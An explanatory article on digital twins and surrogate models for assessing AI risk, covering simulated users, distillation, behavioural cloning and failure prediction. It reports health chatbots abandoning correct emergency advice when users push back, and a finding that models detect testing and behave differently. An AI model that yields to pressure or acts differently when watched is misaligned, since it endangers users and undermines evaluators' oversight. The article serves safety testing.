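# Digital twins for assessing the risks of AI systems: surrogate models, simulated environments and synthetic patients

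## What is a digital twin of an AI system?

A digital twin is a computer simulation of one particular real thing, such as a jet engine, a hospital or a stretch of airspace. Its operators keep it up to date with data from the real thing and use it to predict what the real thing will do. A digital twin of an AI system simulates a chatbot, an AI agent or the software that controls a robot, together with its surroundings. Developers run the simulation many times and record how often and how badly the system fails. Much of the work described as a digital twin simulates only part of the system and its surroundings or has no continuing link to real data, and some of the most relevant work does not use the term.

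Health chatbots show why a digital twin is useful. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested three that run on WhatsApp. One helps teachers and parents in South Africa recognise hearing loss in children, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one screens people in India for a breathing-rehabilitation programme. A medical emergency can come up in the middle of a chat about diet. Testing the chatbots' responses with real people would mean waiting for someone in danger to write in, then watching without intervening, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the users. It wrote to each chatbot's WhatsApp number for up to ten turns, mentioned symptoms gradually, and typically then played them down or argued with the advice. Over more than 5,000 simulated turns, the chatbots showed a pattern of recognising the emergency early on and then retracting their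 advice, although the user had added no new clinical facts. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed that a pregnant user's vaginal bleeding was not a problem because it had followed intercourse. In another, it agreed that a mother could wait until morning with a child who had an ear infection and now a bad headache and sensitivity to light.

The lead authors work at UserTrace, the firm behind the testing tool. They also told the simulated users to push back, because language models that play users are otherwise too cooperative. So the result shows that a user can talk these chatbots out of correct advice, but it gives little idea of how often real users do.

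The case for simulation is even stronger for robots. Developers cannot test a warehouse robot by repeatedly sending it towards workers to see whether it hits one. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that act through physical bodies, notes that systematic tests of this kind would be neither ethical nor legal. It also describes existing simulators as only a partial solution, because safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail outside the lab.

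### What makes a simulation a twin

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), by a committee of the US National Academies, gives the fullest definition. A digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, takes in new data from that system as it changes, has some predictive power, and informs decisions.

A digital twin mimics a particular system. A simulation of diabetes chatbots in general would not be enough to assess the Kenyan one, which has its own instructions, its own underlying language model and users who can often eat only what the canteen serves. Willcox and Segundo, writing as the committee's chair and study director in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, say that an exact replica is not always necessary or even desirable. How much detail the twin needs depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

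Updating means the twin changes when its counterpart does. A twin of an aircraft engine can take in new data after each flight. A twin of a chatbot would take in logs of recent conversations and every change to the chatbot's instructions or underlying model. If real users start asking about a new seven-day water fast, the simulated users should start asking about it too.

A digital twin must predict beyond the data already collected, so a dashboard that counts last month's complaints does not qualify. The committee added this requirement to an older aerospace definition, along with a sentence making the two-way exchange between the real system and the virtual one central. The virtual system's results can change the real one automatically, or a person can read them and act on them. This can be slow. For example, a doctor might update the twin of a tumour after a scan and then plan treatment.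 With a chatbot, a developer might rewrite the instructions or hold back a release. The committee adds that nobody should trust a twin without verification (checking the code), validation (checking the match with reality) and uncertainty quantification (checking the margin of error).

Engineers also sort simulations by the direction in which data flows automatically between the simulation and the real object. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes this scheme as very popular. A digital model, such as a car's design drawing on a computer, has no automatic data flow in either direction. A digital shadow, such as the speed and mileage on a modern car's dashboard, receives data automatically from the real object but sends nothing back. In a digital twin, data flows automatically both ways.

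Definitions of a digital twin differ on the return flow from the twin to the real system. Fuller, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Twin*, require that a change on either side automatically changes the other. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) requires automation only where the twin controls something, and accepts a maintenance crew as the return path elsewhere. For *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), recommendations are enough. Few developers would let a simulation rewrite a live chatbot's instructions unattended, so almost no AI simulation would qualify if the return flow had to be automatic. The National Academies' definition, which allows a person in the loop, is more sensible to apply to AI. It still requires a continuing supply of data from the real system, a requirement most AI simulations don't meet.

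People often use the term "digital twin" loosely outside AI too. Fuller and colleagues made a table comparing the level of integration that various publications claimed with the level they had. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) argues that security concerns make it highly unlikely that its simulation could control the real computing system, so it builds a shadow but still calls it a twin.

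### From rockets to chatbots

*Digital Twins role in the future of product safety* (2026), by Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, traces the practice to NASA's simulations for Apollo 13, long before it had its current name. The modern scheme dates from December 2002, when Michael Grieves showed a slide at the University of Michigan with a real space, a virtual space and a link in each direction. He called it the Mirrored Spaces Model. The phrase "digital twin" came from John Vickers of NASA, where it entered technology plans around 2010. In *Digital Twin* (2017), Grieves and Vickers write that they wanted to use twins to find unpredicted failures before they hurt anyone. A virtual rocket can explode any number of times at almost no cost and without destroying a launch pad. They separate a twin "prototype", which describes a product before anyone has built it, from a twin "instance",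 which stays linked to one physical item for life. A test of an AI system before release can at best use a prototype in their sense.

Most current writing on AI and digital twins is about AI used inside twins of turbines, bodies and cities. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field. A digital twin of an AI system differs from these twins in several ways.

An AI system can have a digital twin even though it is software, since NIST's *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025) allows for twins of non-physical things such as processes. An engine's twin has to be a model of the engine, whereas a tester can connect the actual chatbot to the simulation, as Mittal and colleagues did. The difficulty is then in simulating the chatbot's surroundings. Testers need a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the AI system, mainly when they cannot access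 the original or cannot afford to run it often enough. They can build one by distillation (training on another model's outputs) or behavioural cloning (training on recorded actions).

Engineers can simulate an aircraft starting from the equations of fluid flow, but no equations predict how a language model will answer a worried user who mixes Hindi and English and misspells the name of a medicine. Testers have to run the system many times, because the same opening message can lead to different conversations. An engine wears gradually, but an AI system can change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model, which leaves the existing twin out of date.

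AI systems also pose a problem that engines do not. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, which can distort their behaviour and therefore the test results.

### CSIRO's pattern

The closest thing to a blueprint comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) used a literature review to collect patterns, the software engineering term for reusable solutions. CSIRO's *RAI Digital Twin* (RAI means "responsible AI") describes one of these patterns and two uses for it.

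Before an AI system goes into service, developers run the twin to study how the whole system behaves and what harm it might do. Once the system is in service, the twin takes in real-time data, assesses the system's decisions, and alerts the system or its user before a harmful decision takes effect. CSIRO suggests pairing the twin with a switch that turns the AI component off. A health chatbot, for example, might hold back each reply while the twin simulates how the conversation could continue. That seems feasible in a text chat, but a robot arm that acts many times a second would leave far less time for the simulation.

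CSIRO lists two drawbacks of digital twins. A twin is limited by the quality of its simulation model, and because AI systems are dynamic, it cannot fully represent what happens in the real world. It also costs money to run and maintain, on top of the AI system itself. The same page lists cost-efficiency as a benefit, which could also be true if a twin costs less than the real-world failures it prevents, but CSIRO gives no figures.

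A related pattern, CSIRO's *System-Level RAI Simulation*, covers the design stage and uses no live data. Its simulation model is a surrogate because it mimics the AI system's likely decisions. CSIRO warns that the builders' assumptions may not match reality and that a model made for one use may not adapt easily to another.

The live version of the twin is best read as a proposal, because the known uses that CSIRO gives for the twin are weak support for it. CSIRO lists two driving simulators, NVIDIA DRIVE Sim and rfPro, and Microsoft's drone simulator AirSim. It also lists both driving simulators as known uses of the design-stage pattern, and it doesn't describe any of the three as warning a working AI system in time.

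### The parts of a twin

A complete twin of an AI system contains the system, its environment and the people it deals with. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing the software that controls robot arms, describes this arrangement as a loop. The world is in some state s, which sensors turn into an observation, o = ψ(s). The policy, which is the trained model in control, turns the observation into an action, a = π(o). The world then moves to a new state, s′ = δ(s, a), and the loop starts again. The AI system is π, while ψ and δ describe how the world appears to it and how the world responds.

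Formally, people belong in δ with everything else, but they deserve separate treatment because modelling them requires a different kind of evidence. Builders can use physics to simulate a falling box, but to simulate a frightened mother's reply to a chatbot, they need records of real conversations or a language model that imitates them.

Each part can be real, simulated or recorded. OpenAI's method takes recordings of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that combines all three. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the air traffic control company NATS built it to cover the airspace of the London Area Control Centre. It uses records of more than 20 million flights and a live feed. An AI agent directs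 simulated aircraft in chosen sectors, while aircraft elsewhere follow their real paths, recorded or live.

| Combination | Real part | Simulated part | Example | A twin on the National Academies' definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model in a simulated world | AI system | Environment, people or both | Mittal and colleagues (chatbots) | No: no continuing data |
| | | | Tian and colleagues (robot arms) | No: borrows the name |
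| | | | Pepper and colleagues (air traffic) | Nearly, but of the airspace |
| Surrogate in a simulated world | Only the data behind the models | AI system and its surroundings | CSIRO's design-stage pattern | No: would need live data |
| Real model on recorded inputs | AI system and past conversations | Little, except tools that an agent calls | OpenAI's replayed conversations | Borderline |

In most of these cases, whether a simulation counts as a digital twin depends on how it gets its data, whichever parts are simulated. Mittal and colleagues had local experts compare the simulated users with samples of past conversations, and the findings led to changes in the chatbots over two to four rounds. The simulation therefore represented a particular system and affected decisions about it. But people transferred the data manually during development, so under the engineers' scheme it is a digital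 model, though a useful one. Tian and colleagues do use the term "digital twin", which they define as a virtual representation whose state is kept matched to a physical system. However, their tests use six tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark that doesn't correspond to any particular robot.

The airspace simulation has live data and represents the airspace, with an AI agent placed inside. Its companion paper, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), refers to a two-way connection, but that connection is between the agents and the simulation and does not affect real aircraft. The simulation is therefore a digital shadow by data flow. It would meet the National Academies' definition once its results inform decisions about the real airspace, such as which agents controllers should adopt.

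OpenAI's method has most of the features of a digital twin, although the company does not call it one. It uses recent usage data, produces forecasts that the company can check after release, and influences release decisions. However, the data come from users of the previous model, and the simulation usually stops after one reply, without simulating the user's response to it.

### What "risk" means here

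A twin produces a pile of simulated episodes. To turn them into a risk, the tester has to fix what counts as a situation, an episode and a harm. Risk is then the probability of a harmful outcome over a stated distribution of situations, weighted by severity:

R = Σₓ p(x) · h(x) · w(x)

Here x is a type of situation, p(x) is its share of real use, h(x) is the probability that an episode in that situation ends in harm, and w(x) is the average severity of that harm.

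The distribution is the full set of shares p(x), and changing it can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency that the user plays down, and the chatbot withdraws its correct advice in 30% of those. The failure rate is then 30% in a test made up only of such emergencies, but 3 in 10,000 over all conversations. Both figures are correct, but quoting either without its distribution would mislead. OpenAI uses recent traffic as its distribution, which is reasonable as long as people do not start using the new model differently.

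Severity can have the opposite effect. Suppose that the chatbot unnecessarily sends someone to a clinic in 2% of the remaining conversations, and that this harm has weight 1 while a missed emergency has weight 100. The total risk is then about 0.05 per conversation. Missed emergencies make up about 1.5% of the harmful episodes but 60% of the risk.

An episode, or run, is one simulated sequence from start to finish. For a robot, it is the series of states and actions that the loop produces. For a software agent, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the recorded reasoning steps, tool calls and observations a trajectory. A run of the health chatbots lasted up to ten turns and ended early if the chatbot handed over to a clinician or the simulated user had no more questions. The chatbots abandoned their correct advice only after the user pushed back,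 so a run that stopped at the first reply would have been too short to show the failure.

The harm threshold is the rule that classifies runs as harmful or harmless. Tian and colleagues write each safety requirement as a true-or-false test on the record of the run. They check this separately from whether the robot finished its task, since a robot can finish and still do something dangerous on the way. For the chatbots, another language model judged each conversation against criteria that local experts had set. A simulated conversation can show that the chatbot withdrew its advice, but not whether a real mother would have gone to hospital anyway or whether her child would have been harmed. More runs of the same simulation cannot show how often bad advice leads to injury, so that estimate has to come from clinical evidence or expert judgement.

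## How is a surrogate of an AI system built?

Testers who can run the real AI system should usually do so, because a surrogate adds its own errors to those of the simulated environment.

A surrogate is worth building when the real system is closed, slow, expensive or dangerous to run. A hospital may hold a year of logs from a chatbot whose supplier has since replaced the model behind it. A robot arm needs several seconds to lift a box, however fast the computer testing it. Slow systems are especially hard to test for rare failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs around 10 million runs to estimate its rate to within about 10%. At a minute each on one robot, those runs would take 19 years. For self-driving cars, Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, say that measuring a stable accident rate may take hundreds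 of millions of miles for each configuration of the car.

A surrogate need not replace every test of the real system. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *Towards Affordable On-track Testing for Autonomous Vehicle*, use one to decide which situations to test, but they recommend real tests for the final estimate unless those are too expensive. With a chatbot, a tester can also keep the real system and choose the prompts more cleverly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this for replies that use extreme amounts of computing resources. Its method worked on ten open-weight models and two frontier ones, and it requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so a tester who can do both has little reason to train a surrogate first.

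A surrogate can copy the system's answers, copy its actions step by step, or predict only how a run will end.

### Distillation

To use distillation, the builder must still be able to query the original system. The builder chooses a set of inputs, sends them to the original (the teacher), records the outputs, and trains another model (the student) until its outputs match the teacher's.

How much the student can learn from each query depends on how much detail the teacher returns. Suppose the teacher sorts users' messages by urgency and returns a probability for each level: 90% for "go to a clinic now", 9% for "see a doctor this week" and 1% for "no action needed". These probabilities, called soft labels, carry more information than the top answer alone because they include the 1% chance of a dangerous mistake.

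Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write out the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = α · L_true + (1 − α) · L_teacher

L_true penalises the student for missing the correct answer, and L_teacher penalises it for departing from the teacher's probabilities. A surrogate has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well, so α should be 0, which is also the value that Stanton and colleagues chose for studying how closely students match teachers. The remaining term is

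L_teacher = −τ² · Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

Here zⱼ is the teacher's raw score for answer j, pⱼ is the probability computed from the scores, and qⱼ is the student's probability, computed the same way. For any given p, the loss is lowest when q equals p. The factor τ² keeps training updates similar in size when τ changes.

Raising the temperature, τ, flattens the probabilities. At τ = 1 the teacher's probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. At τ = 4 they become about 53%, 30% and 17%, so the dangerous answer has far more influence on training. After training, the student runs at the normal temperature. At very high temperatures, the student is in effect trained to match all the raw scores equally closely, which may be too much for a small student. Stanton and colleagues note that a moderate value such as 4 lets a small student concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers.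 That makes sense for a student meant for everyday use, but a risk assessor may care most about an answer to which the teacher gives a low probability.

For a language model, the "answers" are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the builder adds up the loss over every position in the text. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often hide. The builder then has only the text of a reply, y, to a prompt, x, and trains the student to make that text likely:

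L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A single recorded reply gives little information about how much a system's replies vary. If a chatbot withdraws its advice in 30% of its replies to a particular conversation, one recording shows either a withdrawal or none. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled the small language model GPT-2 into a smaller one on biomedical questions, with one recorded reply per question. Replies from the smaller models, called students, varied noticeably less than those from GPT-2, their teacher. This does not always happen. In another of their experiments, where every student had the same recorded replies and the same starting point, the students varied very slightly more than the teacher.

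Their simplest remedy is to record k replies to each prompt and average the loss over them. With five replies instead of one, the correlation between the teacher's variability and the student's (R²) nearly doubled, from 0.071 to 0.138, but was still low. More samples also do little to capture rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of replies, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time.

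The student may not closely copy the teacher even with plenty of queries. Stanton and colleagues found large disagreements between the two even when the student had the capacity to match the teacher exactly.

### Cloning an agent from its logs

An agent's output is a series of actions, each of which changes what it has to deal with next. Behavioural cloning trains a surrogate on logs of such runs. In the notation of the loop described earlier, the log contains pairs of an observation o and the action a that the agent took. The builder trains a surrogate policy π̂ to make the recorded actions likely:

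L_clone = −Σₜ log π̂(aₜ | oₜ)

This has the same form as the text-only distillation loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that predicting the next token is a special case of behavioural cloning, in which each token is an action and the text so far is the situation.

The observation has to include everything the original system used. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the observation for a language-model agent as the task, all the agent's earlier actions and everything its tools returned. If a log leaves out the agent's hidden instructions, or the images from a robot's second camera, some of the recorded actions will seem to have no cause. The clone can then at best learn how often each action occurs in situations that look alike.

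Cloning requires only the original system's records, so it is the natural method when the assessor can no longer query the system. However, nobody can then find out what the original would have done in a situation missing from the log.

### Why cloning errors compound

A clone trained on recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane may make a small steering error and drift towards the kerb. The driver never did this, so no recording shows how to steer back, and the clone may make further errors.

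Suppose a run has T steps, a wrong action costs at most 1, and the clone differs from the original with probability ε per step in situations that the original reaches. The worst case then follows in a few lines:

1. At each step, the chance that the clone goes wrong for the first time is at most about ε.
2. After that, it may be in unfamiliar situations and go wrong at every remaining step, at a cost of up to T.
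3. There are T steps at which this can start, so the expected extra cost is at most T × ε × T = T²ε.

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it and notes that it is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost grows with the square of the run's length.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the clone leaves the original's path in about 1% of runs. The loss in each of those runs can be as high as 100, so the bound on the average loss over all runs is 1. If the clone could recover immediately, the loss in each would be about 1, and the average would be about 0.01, or Tε.

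Ross and colleagues showed how to get close to that lower figure. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the original agent and train a clone on the recordings.
2. Run the clone and save the situations that it gets into.
3. Ask the original what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new clone, and repeat.

The clone that drifts towards the kerb now gets examples of steering back. In the early rounds, the original can also take some of the actions, because a poor clone would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

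The exact bound for a clone with error ε in the situations its own actions lead to is uTε, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the original takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when recovery takes only a few steps, but it can be as large as T when the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database, and the bound is then T²ε again.

These bounds add up losses over every step, but many risk estimates count only whether a run ended in harm. Each run then counts as 0 or 1, and the clone's rate of harm differs from the original's by no more than the chance that the clone leaves the original's path. In the example, that chance is 0.01, even without correction. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a chatbot that gives way in 30% of emergencies, but it is 100 times the rate being estimated for a robot that hits someone once in 10,000 runs.

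### When the errors do not compound

For years, researchers took quadratic growth to be the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. Their result applies when the builder uses the logarithmic loss given above, the original always takes the same action in the same situation, and the original's behaviour is among those that the clone could learn exactly. With n recorded runs, the clone's extra cost is then at most

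8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible total cost of a run, |Π| is the number of different policies the clone could learn, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the run does not appear directly. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, provided that the clone uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If a run counts only as harmful or harmless, R = 1 and the bound does not grow with T at all.

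The older bound still holds, but it starts from a given error per step. Foster and colleagues start instead from the number of recorded runs. They show that the logarithmic loss makes better use of those runs because it fits the probability of whole runs. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between clone and original did not widen as runs got longer.

Most chatbots, however, choose their words partly at random. For random originals, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold can take a hundred times as many recordings. If every step can incur a penalty, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T².

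A surrogate is also usually smaller than the system it imitates, so it may be unable to match it exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can then grow with the length of the text again. Even when the best possible surrogate is close to the system, ordinary next-token training can pick one whose error (on a squared measure of distance between the surrogate's and the system's outputs) is larger than the best surrogate's by a factor proportional to that length. They prove that no step-by-step training method of this kind can avoid such growth in general. Other methods could avoid it in principle but are too slow to be practical.

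Robots can be even harder to clone, because their actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and that longer recordings do not prevent this. An error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore has the clone commit to several actions at a time, and adds deliberate exploration away from the usual path to the recordings.

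*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of drift in language-model agents. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two smaller coding agents cloned from it. At every turn, they converted the history of each run into a list of numbers and measured how far the clones' lists were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

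To correct this, the researchers let a clone start a task and had Claude take over at a random turn. A clone trained on 961 of these mixed runs and 961 ordinary recordings solved 39% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. A clone trained on 3,000 ordinary recordings solved 36%.

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, they randomly picked the teacher or the student to act, but always trained the student on the teacher's action. They measured the student's divergence from the teacher in situations that the student reached. With plain cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training went on, while with correction it stayed near 0.10. Their method uses only the teacher's text, so it would also work on a commercial model whose probabilities are not available.

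The aim of both studies was to build a better coding agent. An agent can fix more bugs without failing on the same ones as its teacher, so neither set of scores shows that correction produces a good surrogate for risk. The fall in divergence is more relevant because divergence measures how closely the agent imitates its teacher.

### Predicting the outcome directly

An outcome surrogate predicts how a run will end without simulating the steps in between, so errors cannot build up from step to step. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes the type used to test game-playing and robot-control agents, a model that needs little compute and estimates the probability of failure from the configuration of the test environment.

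Gong and colleagues built a surrogate for a car that has to react when another car cuts in ahead of it. Two numbers describe each scenario x: the gap between the cars at that moment and how fast the gap is changing. The output is the smallest gap that follows, which serves as a safety margin.

They used a Gaussian process, a method that assumes similar scenarios have similar results. A formula called the kernel states how similar two scenarios are:

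k(x, x′) = a² · exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / lⱼ²)

Here a sets how much the margin varies overall, and lⱼ sets how far input j must change before the results become nearly unrelated. After tests of scenarios X with measured margins Y, the predicted margin for a new scenario x has this mean and variance:

m(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ Y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested scenarios. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured margins, and the variance shrinks near tested scenarios.

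Suppose a is 10 metres and the only test so far left a margin of 10 metres. For a new scenario with a correlation of 0.8 to the tested one, the predicted margin is 0.8 × 10 = 8 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 metres. The chance of a crash, meaning a margin below zero, is about 9%. For a scenario unrelated to the test, the prediction is just the starting assumption, a margin of zero with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the chance of a crash is 50%. The surrogate's uncertainty therefore shows where it has too little data.

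The tester can use that uncertainty to choose the next test. Huang and colleagues propose testing the most ambiguous scenario, the one whose real result is most likely to contradict the prediction. In the example, that is the unrelated scenario. Gong and colleagues choose the test that should most reduce the uncertainty in the overall accident rate, so their choice also depends on how common each scenario is on real roads. After each test, the tester updates the surrogate and chooses again.

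This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In one version of the problem, Gong and colleagues counted any gap under three metres as an accident. The true accident rate, over 414,770 cut-ins recorded on real roads, was about 0.0015. After 82 tests, the estimate was within 10% of the true rate in about 70% of repeated attempts. Random testing would need roughly 72,000 tests for the same precision. Adding a coarser simulation that needed a fifth as much computation per run reduced the total computation to the equivalent of 38 tests.

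However, the "car" was itself a short formula, and the scenario had only two inputs. Gaussian processes work well on problems like this, where a slightly larger gap leads to a slightly larger margin. Conversations have no obvious numerical inputs like these, and changing one word, such as "can" to "can't", may change a chatbot's reply completely.

A surrogate's predictions of rare events are also hard to check. Huang and colleagues compared their surrogate with 5,000 simulated lane changes, only five of which brought the cars within two metres of each other. The surrogate correctly predicted three or four of the five, depending on a setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, and produced no false alarms. Changing that setting can therefore raise the predicted rate by a third. Huang and colleagues used the same 5,000 cases to choose the setting, so the comparison is not an independent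 test.

Agents with more complicated surroundings need more flexible models. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, trains a classifier on the starting configurations and outcomes recorded in an agent's training log, then searches for configurations with a high predicted chance of failure. *DreamTest* (2026) also uses each step in the log. Its surrogate imitates both the agent and its environment by predicting what the agent will observe and do next, and whether the run will end in failure. The tester can then inspect a whole simulated run, but errors can compound again.

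Test results from one agent can also help predict the failures of another. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a failure predictor on a stand-in agent, then corrects it with results from the real one. It defines the "surrogate-to-real gap" for each starting state as the true probability of failure minus the predicted probability, and it chooses tests of the real agent to shrink that gap.

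### Predicting when language models fail

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It predicts whether a model will solve a maths or coding problem before the model starts writing its answer, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. The measure of difficulty the probes found was specific to each model and differed from human judgements, which suggests that a tester cannot simply ask people which questions an AI will get wrong. However, probes require access to the model's internals, and an assessor with that access can normally run the model too.

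Simple predictors can work from text alone. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) describes one that uses only the words and pairs of words in an agent's instructions and run. After training on 13,248 runs labelled as successes or failures, it classified runs correctly 82.2% of the time. It scores 128 runs in about 0.13 seconds on a single processor thread, but something else has to produce the runs first.

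A predictor can also score well without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. If half the tasks are nearly impossible, it can do so by recognising those tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examines this problem for coding agents. It hides the task description and the model's name from the predictor, although the run may still reveal both. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares predictors with a control that has no access to the run and assigns every attempt at a task the same failure rate. The control does no better than chance at distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task.

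Whether this is a flaw depends on what the predictor is for. Stopping a bad run halfway requires a predictor that can distinguish it from a good run at the same task. But a predictor that has learned only which situations are hard can still supply h(x), the average chance of harm in each type of situation, which is what a risk estimate needs.

### Choosing the queries

Every kind of surrogate is limited by the situations in its data, and the logs of a well-behaved system contain few failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a log of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example. A surrogate trained on a log with no example would have no data showing that the chatbot can give dangerous advice.

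*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) proves that random sampling can fail to show a learner which expert it is dealing with when the possible experts give different answers only in rare situations. If the situation that distinguishes them has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being drawn, a learner that inspects 500 randomly drawn situations can still be wrong at least 39% of the time, even if the expert gives a verdict on all 500. A learner that can make up its own situations, using each verdict to choose the next one, needs only a small number of them.

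A builder with access to the original system should choose queries deliberately rather than rely on ordinary traffic. For a health chatbot, the queries should include many emergencies in which the user argues with the advice. Emergencies can make up half of the training data even if they are one in 1,000 real conversations, because the surrogate learns how the chatbot responds to each kind of conversation, and the tester uses p(x) to restore the real proportions when calculating the risk.

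Selecting runs by how they ended distorts the failure rate that the surrogate learns. If a chatbot fails in 100 of 1,000 recorded emergencies, and the builder keeps all the failures but only 100 of the successes, the surrogate will learn a failure rate of 50% instead of 10%.

Builders of coding agents make the opposite selection. Lauffer and colleagues discarded every run in which the code failed its tests or the agent got stuck repeating itself. This suited their purpose, since the larger agent's score fell from 40% to 36.4% without the second filter. A surrogate meant to show how often an agent fails or gets stuck would need the discarded runs.

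Training logs, like the ones INDAGO uses, contain many failures because the agent was still learning. But many of these failures come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, so they are more useful for choosing where to test the finished agent than for estimating how often it fails.

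## How faithfully does a surrogate reproduce the original?

A surrogate can perform a task as well as the original and still be a poor copy, because it may fail on different inputs. This matters to a risk assessor, who is studying the original's failures, but hardly at all to someone who only wants a cheaper model.

### Measuring fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate's most likely answer matches the original's. It is easy to compute for a system that picks from a fixed list of answers, but it leaves out the probabilities of the other answers.

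Average divergence does. For each input, the tester compares the original's probabilities p with the surrogate's probabilities q using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, then averages over all inputs:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, but a surrogate with a low divergence can still make a serious error. In the earlier example, the system that sorts messages by urgency gives one message probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the last for the dangerous answer "no action needed". One surrogate gives 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%, which makes the dangerous answer a hundred times too rare. Another gives 80%, 19% and 1%, which gets the dangerous answer right. Their divergences are 0.037 and 0.039, so the first surrogate scores slightly better. Both have perfect top-1 agreement on this message.

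A risk assessor therefore also needs to measure agreement on failures alone. This means finding what share of the original's failures the surrogate repeats, since it misses the rest, and what share of the surrogate's failures also occur in the original, since the others are false alarms.

### Separating imitation from competence

Two good models often agree even if neither has copied the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of inputs. The 75% and 95% models agree on at least 70% of inputs, because they must both be right on at least that many. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60%. The 75% model agrees with the best model more often than the 55% model does only because it is more accurate.

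To allow for this, the researchers independently trained a second teacher and distilled a control student from it by the same procedure. They measured how often the control student agreed with the first teacher, whose answers had not been used to train it. If, for example, the first teacher's own student agrees with it on 86% of inputs and the control student agrees with it on 84%, only the difference of two percentage points is evidence of imitation. The builder of a surrogate for a commercial chatbot could make a similar control by distilling a student from a rival company's chatbot.

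### Good students that disagree with their teachers

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case, a small network that reads handwritten digits. They trained this network, the teacher, on only 200 images, which left it about 85% accurate. They then trained a student network of the same design on the teacher's answers to as many as 758,000 images. The student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have repeated more than nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes.

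They had much less success with a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The student again had the same design as its teacher, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. With little extra training data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so it can't have been a faithful copy. When the teacher was five networks whose predictions were averaged, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. The control students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much, so most of the agreement came from general skill at recognising photographs.

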